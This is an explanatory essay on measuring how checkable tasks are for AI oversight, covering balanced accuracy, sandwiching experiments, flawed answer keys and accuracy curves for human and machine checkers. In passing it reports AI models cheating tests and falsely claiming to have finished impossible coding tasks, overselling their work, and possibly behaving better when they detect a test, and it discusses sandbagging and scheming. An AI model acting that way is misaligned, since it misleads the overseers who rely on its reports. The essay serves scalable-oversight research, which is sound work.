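# Measuring how checkable a task is

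## What it means to measure how checkable a task is

A task is checkable to the extent that someone other than the producer of an output can tell right outputs from wrong ones. This matters in AI safety because people or other models accept or reject what an AI system produces, and their verdicts shape what the system learns or determine whether a company deploys it. Some tasks are clearly easier to check than others, but what we should measure to quantify the difference is less obvious than it looks.

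Suppose a reviewer at an AI company has one hour to review a forty-page analysis. An AI research agent wrote the analysis after running experiments on a newer model, and its conclusion is that the newer model behaves honestly. The conclusion is unsound because the agent saved its test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) as scheming_test.py, and the newer model could read the file name. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the experiments show very little. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives this choice of file name as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. The file name appears only once in the analysis, in an appendix of code.

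The agent is the producer here and the reviewer is the checker. The checker resources are the hour, the reviewer's training, a search tool and perhaps a second AI that writes critiques. A checker who has this kind of AI help is an assisted judge. If someone had set up the exercise to see whether the reviewer would catch the file name, that person would hold an answer key, which is a record of the truth hidden from the checker. In ordinary work nobody holds an answer key, so nobody learns whether the reviewer was right to accept the analysis.

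The reviewer can't rely on the agent's own summary either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. In the extreme case of coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, according to the developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

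The verdict also matters beyond this one document, because the company may deploy the newer model on the basis of the analysis and then use it to test its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research programme in which Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and humans hand over more of the work at each round. Each round is a bootstrapping step, in which a supervisor trains or approves a stronger system that then becomes the next supervisor. The hope is that if the gap in ability stays small each time, Agent N will remain able to vet Agent N+1. Jan Leike was already writing about "bootstrapping a solution to the alignment problem" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022. The weakness of this approach is that a model approved because of a bad analysis then helps write the next analysis.

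### Checkability as a relation

How checkable is the task of judging whether a model is honest? The question has no answer as it stands, because it leaves out who did the work, who is checking it and what they have to check it with. A measurable version has four arguments:

$$A(T,P,C,R)=\tfrac12\big(\Pr[\text{accept}\mid\text{right}]+\Pr[\text{reject}\mid\text{wrong}]\big)$$

Here $T$ is a type of task, $P$ is the producer, $C$ is the checker and $R$ is the checker's resources. The probabilities are taken over the outputs that $P$ produces on tasks of type $T$. The first probability is the pass rate for correct outputs, the second is the detection rate, and their average is the balanced accuracy. A checker that decides by flipping a fair coin has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, and a checker that accepts every output also scores 50%.

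If we first change only the task, keeping the same agent, reviewer and hour, and ask just whether the agent's code reproduces the numbers in its results, the reviewer can find out by running the code. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar effect when language models checked solutions to several kinds of problem. Sudoku and 3SAT (a logic problem that asks whether true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions) are slow to solve and quick to check, and the models' accuracy as checkers was high relative to their accuracy as solvers. Matrix multiplication lacked this advantage, which the paper attributes to the absence of any shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' algorithm is such a shortcut, though. It multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results, which takes much less computation than redoing the multiplication and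 catches a wrong product at least half the time on each try. A checker who knows this algorithm and can run code has an easier task than one who doesn't, so even this textbook contrast between tasks depends partly on the checker.

A much weaker agent may produce an analysis that contradicts itself on page three, which a reviewer can catch in five minutes. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as checkers with 15 models as producers, the producer's strength had only a mild effect on how often checkers recognised correct responses but a large effect on how often they caught incorrect ones. Weak producers made more surface errors, such as self-contradictions. A weak agent can also make a task look less checkable than it is. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year span. The earliest attempts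 were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, and anyone who saw only those attempts would have called the task unverifiable. Those attempts were easy to reject, but the early models could not have supported a check that told better attempts from worse.

There is a mathematical reason for the producer's place in the relation. Write $D_+$ for the distribution of right outputs as the checker sees them, and $D_-$ for the distribution of wrong ones. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) invokes a standard result, Le Cam's method, which limits any accept-or-reject checker by the total variation distance between the two distributions, a number that runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. For balanced accuracy the limit is

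$$A\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(D_+,D_-)\big).$$

If a strong producer's wrong analyses read so much like its right ones that the distance between them is 0.2, no checker with that view of them can be more than 60% accurate. The limit depends on what the checker sees. It applies to a reviewer who gets through only the summary and ten pages, but not to someone who reads and understands all the files, because the bad analysis's files contain the telltale name.

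The reviewer could instead be an engineer who ran the same kind of experiment by hand last week and remembers worrying about what the tested model could see. *benchmarking real work* proposes collecting test tasks as a by-product of real software work, because an engineer who has just done a job can grade an AI's attempt at it with far less effort than someone who starts from scratch.

Of the resources a reviewer could be given, a list of every file name that the tested model could read might help more than a week of time. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the general point that work done in advance can make a hard check easy, as when a competition problem comes with its answer or a programming exercise comes with thorough test cases. However, in *Sherlock* (2025), a study of checks inside AI agents' workflows, verification that used more resources did not reliably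 improve accuracy, and redundant checks sometimes lowered it by introducing conflicting judgements.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) tries to classify tasks by their own properties rather than by the checker's resources. It calls a task fully verifiable if the input determines the answer, ideally verifiable if the input and some missing but obtainable context determine it together, and unverifiable otherwise. This is a useful account of whether a right answer exists, but a poor guide to whether anyone can recognise one, since the paper acknowledges that the answer to a "fully verifiable" task may be intractable to compute. In the middle category, whether a task can be checked still depends on the checker's resources, because the checker may or may not have the missing context.

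A value of $A$ is an average over the items in a type of task, and the average can mislead. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that the rates at which AI judges passed right and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65). On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, using separate rates for each issue instead of one pooled pair cut the paper's forecast error from 5.35 points to 2.74.

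### Earlier notions, and what they leave unmeasured

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came to the subject because he was worried about sandbagging, which is performing below one's ability. His hypothesis of "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", which he also discusses in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, is roughly that if a model can do a task, and you can check whether it has, then with rare exceptions existing training methods will get the model to do it. A task is checkable in this sense if you are in a position to know that the model has done it, even if you could not do it yourself. "You" can be one person or a large group running slow, expensive evaluations with whatever AI help is available. AI systems that do tasks this group can check may then help it check more.

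Carlsmith acknowledges that his definition is rough, which is reasonable for his purpose. But it sets $C$ and $R$ near their maximum, and both are lower for the reviewer with an hour. It also classifies each task only as checkable or not, so it doesn't measure how many errors slip through. Whether help from AI systems really enlarges the set of checkable tasks, round after round, depends on how many errors slip through in each round.

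Wei comes closer to a scale. According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Karpathy draws much the same link between verification and automation. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates tightly with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Only the correlation with quality is close to accuracy. Speed and volume concern the resources that checking takes. Wei lists agreement under the heading "objective truth", but people can agree on something that is far from true. The law's proportionality is only figurative, because Wei attaches no numbers to the five properties and does not say how to trade one against another.

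Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks relies more on agreement among experts. As Bowkis and colleagues summarize it, a crisp task has clear criteria, success is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, while on a fuzzy task reasonable experts may disagree. Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the supervisor's problem as sorting right from wrong without access to the ground truth, on tasks that "might not have one crisp, correct answer". But experts can agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, so a poll of them would have made its existence look like a crisp question.

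The aether example comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who divide fuzzy tasks further. Saying whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the criteria, but people do it well. A "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" also lacks clear criteria, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Asking more people would tend to cancel out random errors, but not errors that lean the same way. This is the only one of the four notions that includes error in its definition, and a number would be most useful for tasks of this sort. The paper places examples along a spectrum without units, and measuring how flawed the judgement is would require knowing the right answers. It therefore proposes stand-ins for which the answers are available: tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, and finished research projects too recent for the AI to have seen.

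### Different reasons for a low score

Reviewers given an hour might score 60% on each of several tasks for unrelated reasons. Some checks just need more reviewer time. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, but a reviewer with enough paid hours can finish. Other checks involve a wait that extra reviewers can't shorten. Wei's example is a new diet, which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits to people.

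Other tasks are ill-defined. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, tells task writers to reject requests like "make this game more fun", because no reliable line separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. A score of 60% on such a task means only that reviewers matched somebody's opinion 60% of the time. Some outputs are beyond the checker's comprehension. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some arguments for the safety of very capable systems may rest on concepts that humans cannot follow, in which case more money or time might not help. They also point out that it is too dangerous to test a possibly misaligned system by putting it where it could do serious harm and seeing what it does.

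A single number measured at one level of resources hides all of this. Plotting accuracy against resources (an accuracy curve) shows part of it. For the essay, accuracy should rise as the hours increase, while for the incomprehensible argument it may stay near 50%. For the diet, the resource axis needs to be calendar time. For the game, accuracy can't be plotted until someone defines "fun".

### Two measurements and their purpose

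Researchers have two main ways to measure how checkable a task is. They can give checkers outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, hide the answer key, and count how often the verdicts are right as time, compute and assistance grow. This estimates $A$ directly. Where no key exists, they can have several assisted judges work separately on the same outputs and record how often the verdicts match. *Good Benchmarks* has a rough counterpart to each in its requirements for a good task. The task must be "verifiable", so that the check catches errors and accepts correct solutions, and "well-specified", so that two experts who each wrote a check would pass the same solutions. The guide is right to list these separately, because two experts can write matching checks that both miss the file name.

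These measurements are worth making because of their use in the bootstrapping step, where the supervisor $C_N$, with resources $R_N$, judges outputs from the stronger system $P_{N+1}$. The quantity of interest is $A(T,P_{N+1},C_N,R_N)$. Supervision of the new system is inadequate when this value is too low for the decision that depends on it, such as whether to let the system vet its successor. An answer key would show whether the value is too low, but keys exist mainly for tasks that somebody can already judge. The reviewer with the forty-page analysis could quickly get a second opinion, but it is much harder to get a key for whether the newer model is honest.

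## Scoring checkers against a hidden answer key

An experimenter can score checkers by giving non-experts a task that experts can judge but they can't. The experts' answers become the key, and the non-experts stand in for supervisors whose AI system knows more than they do.

The experimenter picks questions that experts can settle, such as questions about contract law, and hides the correct answers from the checkers. A model then answers the questions. The checkers, who don't know contract law, receive the model's answers and some form of help, such as a chat with the model, a list of points to look up or a pair of opposing arguments. They judge whether each answer is right and say how confident they are, and the experimenter compares their verdicts with the answer key. Repeating the experiment with more time or better help would trace out an accuracy curve, but even a single run's result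 is easy to misread.

### Sandwiching

The design comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was health advice from the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 contained more information about symptoms and remedies than the people one might ask on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on cases like this, where a model is more capable than its overseers in one narrow respect, to prepare for models that are more capable in nearly every respect.

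The name "sandwiching" refers to the model being more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. In the medical case, people with no clinical training would try to get reliable advice from the model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and clinicians would judge the result at the end. Replying to a comment on her post, Cotra stressed that the experts should be completely absent from training and contribute no data to it. If they helped, the experiment would no longer resemble the future case, in which there are no experts to ask.

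One commenter on the post objected that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, but not on what it would mean for an AI system to do good things in general. This does limit the method, which can only score tasks that have an accepted answer and needs stand-ins for the others.

### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A checker who accepts everything agrees with the key 90 times, so their raw accuracy is 90%. Their pass rate for correct outputs is 100% and their detection rate is 0%, which makes their balanced accuracy 50%.

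A more careful checker rejects six of the ten wrong answers but also nine of the 90 right ones. Their pass rate is 90%, their detection rate is 60% and their balanced accuracy is 75%. For most purposes they do better than the checker who never looked, because only four of the 85 answers they let through are wrong. But their raw accuracy is lower, at 87%.

If a share $q$ of the outputs is right, and the checker has pass rate $a$ and detection rate $d$, then raw accuracy is $qa+(1-q)d$, while accepting everything scores $q$. The checker beats blind acceptance only if

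$$\frac{d}{1-a}>\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, a checker must reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it rejects right ones to score above the model's own accuracy. If the model is right 99% of the time, the factor is 99. A raw score just above the model's accuracy can therefore reflect very good checking, while a checker with no skill can score just below it.

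Balanced accuracy avoids this problem but is harder to estimate, because a good model supplies few wrong answers. If checkers catch six out of ten wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Several experiments get more wrong answers by assigning the model to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Checkers who know this have no reason to trust the model, whereas a real supervisor usually has good reason to. Their behaviour may well depend on $q$, even though the formula for balanced accuracy doesn't contain it.

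The confidence ratings can also be used to test calibration separately. A checker is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To calculate a calibration error, the experimenter groups verdicts by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. A checker can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, one who reports 50% on every item of an evenly split set is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration is still useful because it lets a supervisor identify doubtful verdicts and have them rechecked.

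### The first test

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified form of sandwiching at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could talk to a model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced live experts.

The experiment used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams, and many require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants had five minutes, so they were non-experts only because they lacked time. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model and then a different 100 without it, and rated their confidence each time.

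| Who answered | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
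| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, by about ten points even against the best prompting. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and their calibration got worse. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions but was right on 81% of them.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment. They excluded one participant from each group because the two had scored 84% and 89% without help, too high for plausible non-experts. This also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could do, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

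The results are also harder to use as a measure of checkability because participants chose among four answers and weren't asked to accept or reject a particular output. The accuracies in the table are for a person and a model working together, so they don't show how often the person caught the model's mistakes.

### Checkers who know that the model is usually right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) put people in a position closer to a real supervisor's. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and two studies tested whether help would let them do better than if they simply trusted it. The paper's extended version (2025) gives more detail on both studies.

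In Study 1, each of 192 people recruited through the site Prolific answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-3.5 had earlier answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants first gave their own best guess, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and gave a revised probability. Before the chat, half of them also read the model's argument for each answer.

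The participants started at 55% accuracy and finished at 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's earlier answers. Those who had read the opposing arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the readers did not improve significantly more than the others.

People who read both arguments did answer more accurately than the others on questions where the model's earlier answer was wrong (p < 0.001). This finding deserves some caution because the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. Readers of both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall. They may have become better at telling its mistakes from its correct answers, or they may just have trusted it less. A test of the first possibility did not show that the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong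 ones.

The counts in the extended version allow a rough estimate of balanced accuracy. The model's earlier answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and they finished on the right answer in 72 of those cases, a detection rate of 37.5%. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. The average of the two rates is about 60%, ten points above the 50% that blind acceptance would score, even though participants did worse than blind acceptance on raw accuracy.

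Even 60% probably overstates participants' ability to check answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat, so participants only had to agree with it. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. That is real checking, but looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose wrong answers were consistent.

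Study 2 gave people more time and better tools. It paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to each answer 48 questions in similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48. For each question, half of the participants also received six follow-up questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

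The guidance didn't help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19), and accepting every answer without checking would again have scored 75%. In the first wave of participants, those with guidance did significantly worse than those without. The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, whose members could earn a $15 bonus for the most correct answers. The guidance was mediocre. Experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer on problems GPT-4 had got wrong.

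When 75% of the outputs are right, a raw score of 74% is compatible with any balanced accuracy from 49% to 83%. The confidence ratings are more useful. Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even on the questions where it was wrong. If they had weighed the evidence correctly, research should on average have lowered their confidence in wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

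It is less clear whether seeing the model's answer first caused the trouble. Ten other people worked on the same questions with web search alone and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. These two scores suggest that seeing the answer first may have hurt, but the group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. They also say their null results apply to simple protocols in the settings they tested, and have little bearing on the overall promise of scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than the supervisor).

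### What the earlier scores measured

Recchia and colleagues reexamined the 2022 transcripts to find out why Bowman's participants beat their model when Recchia's didn't. On MMLU, conversations that ended in a correct answer had fewer human turns than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6), and people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

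The transcripts can't prove this, since hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever rule people followed. But a rough calculation shows that the rule would have been enough. Suppose a participant knows some share of the MMLU answers outright and guesses among the four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43%. If they keep those answers and copy the model on the remaining 57%, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, the pair scores

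$$0.43+0.57\times0.572\approx0.756.$$

The actual figure was 75.4%. The closeness is partly luck, because people partly know many of the answers and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Still, a participant could have reached this score without judging whether any of the model's statements were true.

On QuALITY, by contrast, participants couldn't know the answers in advance, because the answers were in a story they hadn't read. The same calculation predicts 72%, and the actual figure was 76.8%, though a gap of about five points is weak evidence with 100 questions. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this set. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they had asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text, which is a way of checking its claims.

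The 2022 results were good evidence that people and models can do better together, which is what Bowman and colleagues set out to show. But the MMLU figures should be discounted as measures of how checkable the tasks are, because part of the gain seems to come from people knowing things that this particular model didn't. A person who follows the rule has a detection rate of zero on questions outside their own knowledge. As models come to know everything the checkers know, this part of the gain will shrink towards zero, even if the questions stay the same.

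Later experiments can guard against this by using questions on which unaided checkers score near chance, as Study 1 nearly did, and by reporting the detection rate separately. They can also compare any new form of help with what Recchia and colleagues call open consultancy, in which the checker hears the model argue for the answer it chooses. Experiments have shown that debate between two models helps human judges more than a single adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy.

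### Rejecting an output and finding its error

A checker can reject a wrong output for a bad reason. Two reviewers might both reject the forty-page analysis from the AI company, one because the prose sounds overconfident and the other because the tested model could read the file name scheming_test.py. Both rejections count as detections, but if the agent repeats the mistake in a more modest tone, only the second reviewer is likely to catch it.

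The key can distinguish such cases only if it records where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of this kind, built from questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects, including Lojban. Each contains long worked solutions. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it, sentence by sentence for some subjects. A checker first says whether the solution is correct or flawed, then has to identify any flaw.

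On science questions, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and GPT-4o were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse than the other two at identifying the flaw. Scores for identifying the flaw were lowest in a test built from arguments about computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these arguments, and the human baseline was 26%. In the main test of arguments about code, the best model scored 77% and the human baseline was 60%.

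Naming the error is stronger evidence of checking than giving the right verdict, partly because it is harder to do by luck. A coin flip gives the right verdict half the time, and a checker who rejects everything catches every flawed solution, but picking a step at random from a ten-step solution finds the first error only one time in ten. A third person can also look at a named error and confirm it, which makes it much more useful to a supervisor than a bare rejection.

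*FindTheFlaws* reports accept-or-reject scores as F1, not balanced accuracy, so they need some care to interpret. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts and the share of accepted outputs that are correct. In the surgery dataset, about 69% of the scored sentences are correct, so a checker who accepted every one would have an F1 of 0.81. The best model's 0.94 is less impressive against that baseline than against 0.5.

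Location scores are also imperfect, because people can reasonably disagree about where an argument goes wrong. The researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked it for the first error. Its answer matched that of the people who had written the solutions 79% of the time on science questions and 91% on mathematics. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) attributes the mismatches to an inherent ambiguity in where errors lie. The researchers also used a Claude model to judge whether each description matched the expert's, and it may have been biased towards some styles of explanation, so a checker who found a genuine error but described it unusually could lose the point.

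### Mistakes in the key

This section has so far treated the key as correct, but the people who write keys make mistakes. Bowman and colleagues, who believed they were the first to ask people to answer MMLU questions, found recurring formatting errors, and the maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones. For *FindTheFlaws*, experts reviewed whether each item was unambiguous and ready to use. They approved only 222 of 319 items in the main medical dataset and 120 of 192 in the Lojban one.

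Expert approval doesn't remove every doubt about an answer key. On the approved medical items, whose key drew on several clinicians, one clinician working alone had an F1 of 0.55, while the best model had 0.94. The clinician may have been bad at the task, or the key may include judgements that a competent doctor would dispute.

A faulty key limits how high a checker can score. If 5% of its entries are wrong at random, a perfect checker will get a raw accuracy of 95%. The effect on balanced accuracy can be much worse. For the model that is right on 90 answers out of 100, a key with 5% of its entries flipped lists 14 answers as wrong on average, of which 4.5 are really right. A perfect checker accepts those 4.5, so its measured detection rate falls to 68% and its balanced accuracy to 84%. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same 5% of faulty entries lowers a perfect checker's balanced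 accuracy to 58%, because most of the answers listed as wrong are really right. A key that is good enough for today's model may therefore be useless for a better one.

One remedy is to drop the items experts disagree on. *FindTheFlaws* does this in its sentence-by-sentence datasets, where a sentence counts only if a majority of the expert annotators gave it the same label. This makes the answer key cleaner, but the contested sentences are likely to be among the hardest to check, so the score is for an easier task than the original.

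Mistakes in the key can also raise a score when the people who wrote the key and the checkers scored against it are prone to the same errors. If the experts who prepared the key for the forty-page analysis had also missed the file name, a reviewer who accepted the analysis would get credit for a correct verdict, and a reviewer who spotted the problem would lose a point.

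## How checking accuracy changes with time, compute and assistance

A score against an answer key measures reviewers' accuracy only with the time, compute and assistance they were given. If reviewers with an hour are 60% accurate on documents like the forty-page analysis, the AI company still doesn't know whether a second hour, or an AI that writes critiques, would raise their accuracy to 90% or leave it at 60%. To find out, it would need an accuracy curve, which shows how accuracy changes as reviewers get more time, compute or assistance.

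### Three readings of an accuracy curve

$A(r)$ is a checker's balanced accuracy with resources $r$, when the task, the producer and the checker are fixed. Usually $r$ is a single resource, such as minutes or tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Giving the checker a different kind of help, such as the AI critic, produces a second curve of accuracy over the same minutes.

Someone setting a budget can read three numbers off the curve. The required budget is the smallest $r$ at which accuracy reaches the level needed for the decision. The slope at the current budget is the accuracy gained per extra minute. The ceiling is the highest accuracy that adding more of the resource can achieve.

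A made-up example shows how these can come apart. Suppose that accuracy starts at chance and approaches a ceiling $C$ (not the checker, as it was earlier) at a speed set by a time $t$:

$$A(r)=0.5+(C-0.5)\left(1-e^{-r/t}\right).$$

This formula is only an illustration, not a published law, and real curves may have a different shape. Reviewers' accuracy rises slowly toward a high ceiling on task X and quickly toward a low ceiling on task Y.

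| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling $C$ | 95% | 70% |
| Time $t$ | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Accuracy at 15 minutes | 60% | 66% |
| Slope at 15 minutes (points per minute) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy at two hours | 89% | 70% |
| Time needed for 65% accuracy | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time needed for 80% accuracy | 66 minutes | never |

In an experiment that gave everyone 15 minutes, Y would rank as more checkable than X. The ranking reverses at about 34 minutes, and at two hours accuracy is much higher on X. Accuracy on X is already climbing faster at 15 minutes, which hints at the reversal.

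The ceiling matters most when someone claims that AI help makes a task checkable. Suppose one assistant halves $t$ for task Y, from ten minutes to five, and another leaves $t$ alone but raises the ceiling from 70% to 75%. At 15 minutes, reviewers score about 69% with either assistant, so an experiment with that time limit couldn't distinguish them. At two hours, reviewers score 70% with the first assistant, the same as without it, and 75% with the second. The first assistant saves money, which may be enough for a task like fact-checking a long essay. But the hope behind bootstrapping is that each generation of AI help will let people catch errors they couldn't have caught with any amount of time, which requires a higher ceiling.

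The ceiling is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can test checking with unlimited time, compute or assistance. A flat stretch at the end of a curve suggests a ceiling, but using the same resource differently may raise accuracy above it.

### More compute for a machine checker

Accuracy curves are easiest to measure for machine checkers, because an experimenter can run the same model at many budgets. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They were concerned that AI systems now produce candidate proofs faster than experts can read them. A filter should discard as many wrong proofs as possible while losing very few of the rare correct ones, so they kept the pass rate for correct proofs at 95% or more and measured the share of wrong proofs the checkers caught. They chose fairly weak models as checkers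 to imitate a supervisor who couldn't reliably solve the problems.

The obvious way to use more compute is to have the model judge the same proof many times and reject the proof if enough of the verdicts are negative. On a set of 58 wrong and 50 right solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the model gpt-oss-120b caught 41.4% of the wrong ones with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. The difference is one solution, so the detection rate was essentially flat. On a set of research-level problems, it was 35.6% with either number of votes.

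The gains from voting unsurprisingly level off. If the model rejects a particular wrong proof 30% of the time, more votes only estimate that rate more precisely. If it rejects some right proofs just as often, no threshold can separate them from the wrong one.

Nie and colleagues' alternative, OSVerify, first has the model propose specific errors, looking at the whole proof and then at smaller and smaller parts of it. Separate calls then judge whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2%. OSVerify caught 94.8% after further training of the model that judges the proposed errors. The 41% was therefore a ceiling on voting and a poor measure of how well the same model could check the same proofs if it spent its tokens differently.

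The difference affects how many wrong proofs reach the experts who read what passes the filter. If one candidate proof in 20 is right and the filter keeps 95% of the right ones, the experts would read about twelve wrong proofs for each right one after voting, about three after OSVerify and about one after the trained version.

These curves look somewhat better than a user's would. Each point is the best result the researchers found within a budget, so the curves can't fall even if a larger budget did worse. The researchers also chose the rejection threshold using the solutions they were scoring, which requires an answer key. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other correct solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of correct ones. OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions. Voting caught none, because even requiring a unanimous vote to reject did not meet that target.

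How much extra verdicts help also depends on how many correct solutions the checker may wrongly reject. When Nie and colleagues allowed 10%, extra verdicts on each proposed error soon stopped helping. When they allowed none, going from 10 verdicts to 30 raised gpt-oss-120b's detection rate on the research-level problems from 38.7% to 56.5%. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, because the set has only 35 correct solutions and, when none may be rejected, a single outlier can determine the threshold.

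The researchers also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. In all 11, it found mistakes that experts then confirmed, though the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. This doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes it missed.

Compute can go to producing an answer instead of checking one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on search tasks. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web but fairly easy to confirm, the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 search calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. The gap was smaller on GAIA, which is easier for this model, with 17 calls to find an answer and 11 to check one.

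When GLM-4.5 tried each question eight times and gave its most common answer, it was right 35.7% of the time. Making about 560 more calls for further attempts raised its accuracy to 40.8%. Using about 100 calls to check the existing answers instead raised it to 45%. Per call, checking improved accuracy roughly ten times as much as further attempts did.

The score is for the final answer, not the verifier's verdicts, so this slope is not quite the slope of a checking-accuracy curve. A verifier can only choose among the answers that the search has found. The model K2 found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on about 34% of questions, but its most common answer was right on only 12%. With a verifier choosing, it reached 23%, about half of the possible improvement. Zeng and colleagues varied the verifier's own budget in too few settings to show where its gains would stop. Call counts,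 such as the 18 calls, measure how much work a check took, and a check that takes little work can be inaccurate.

### Reviewers with an AI assistant

Testing people at dozens of budgets is too expensive. The two studies below each measured accuracy only twice, once with an AI assistant or improved display and once without. They can show whether help changed accuracy for roughly the amount of time people spent, but not the level at which accuracy would stop improving.

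A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant fails to respond. The Los Angeles county court handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and links to the relevant quotations in the court filings. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case, and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group. The answer key was the majority view of three trained annotators.

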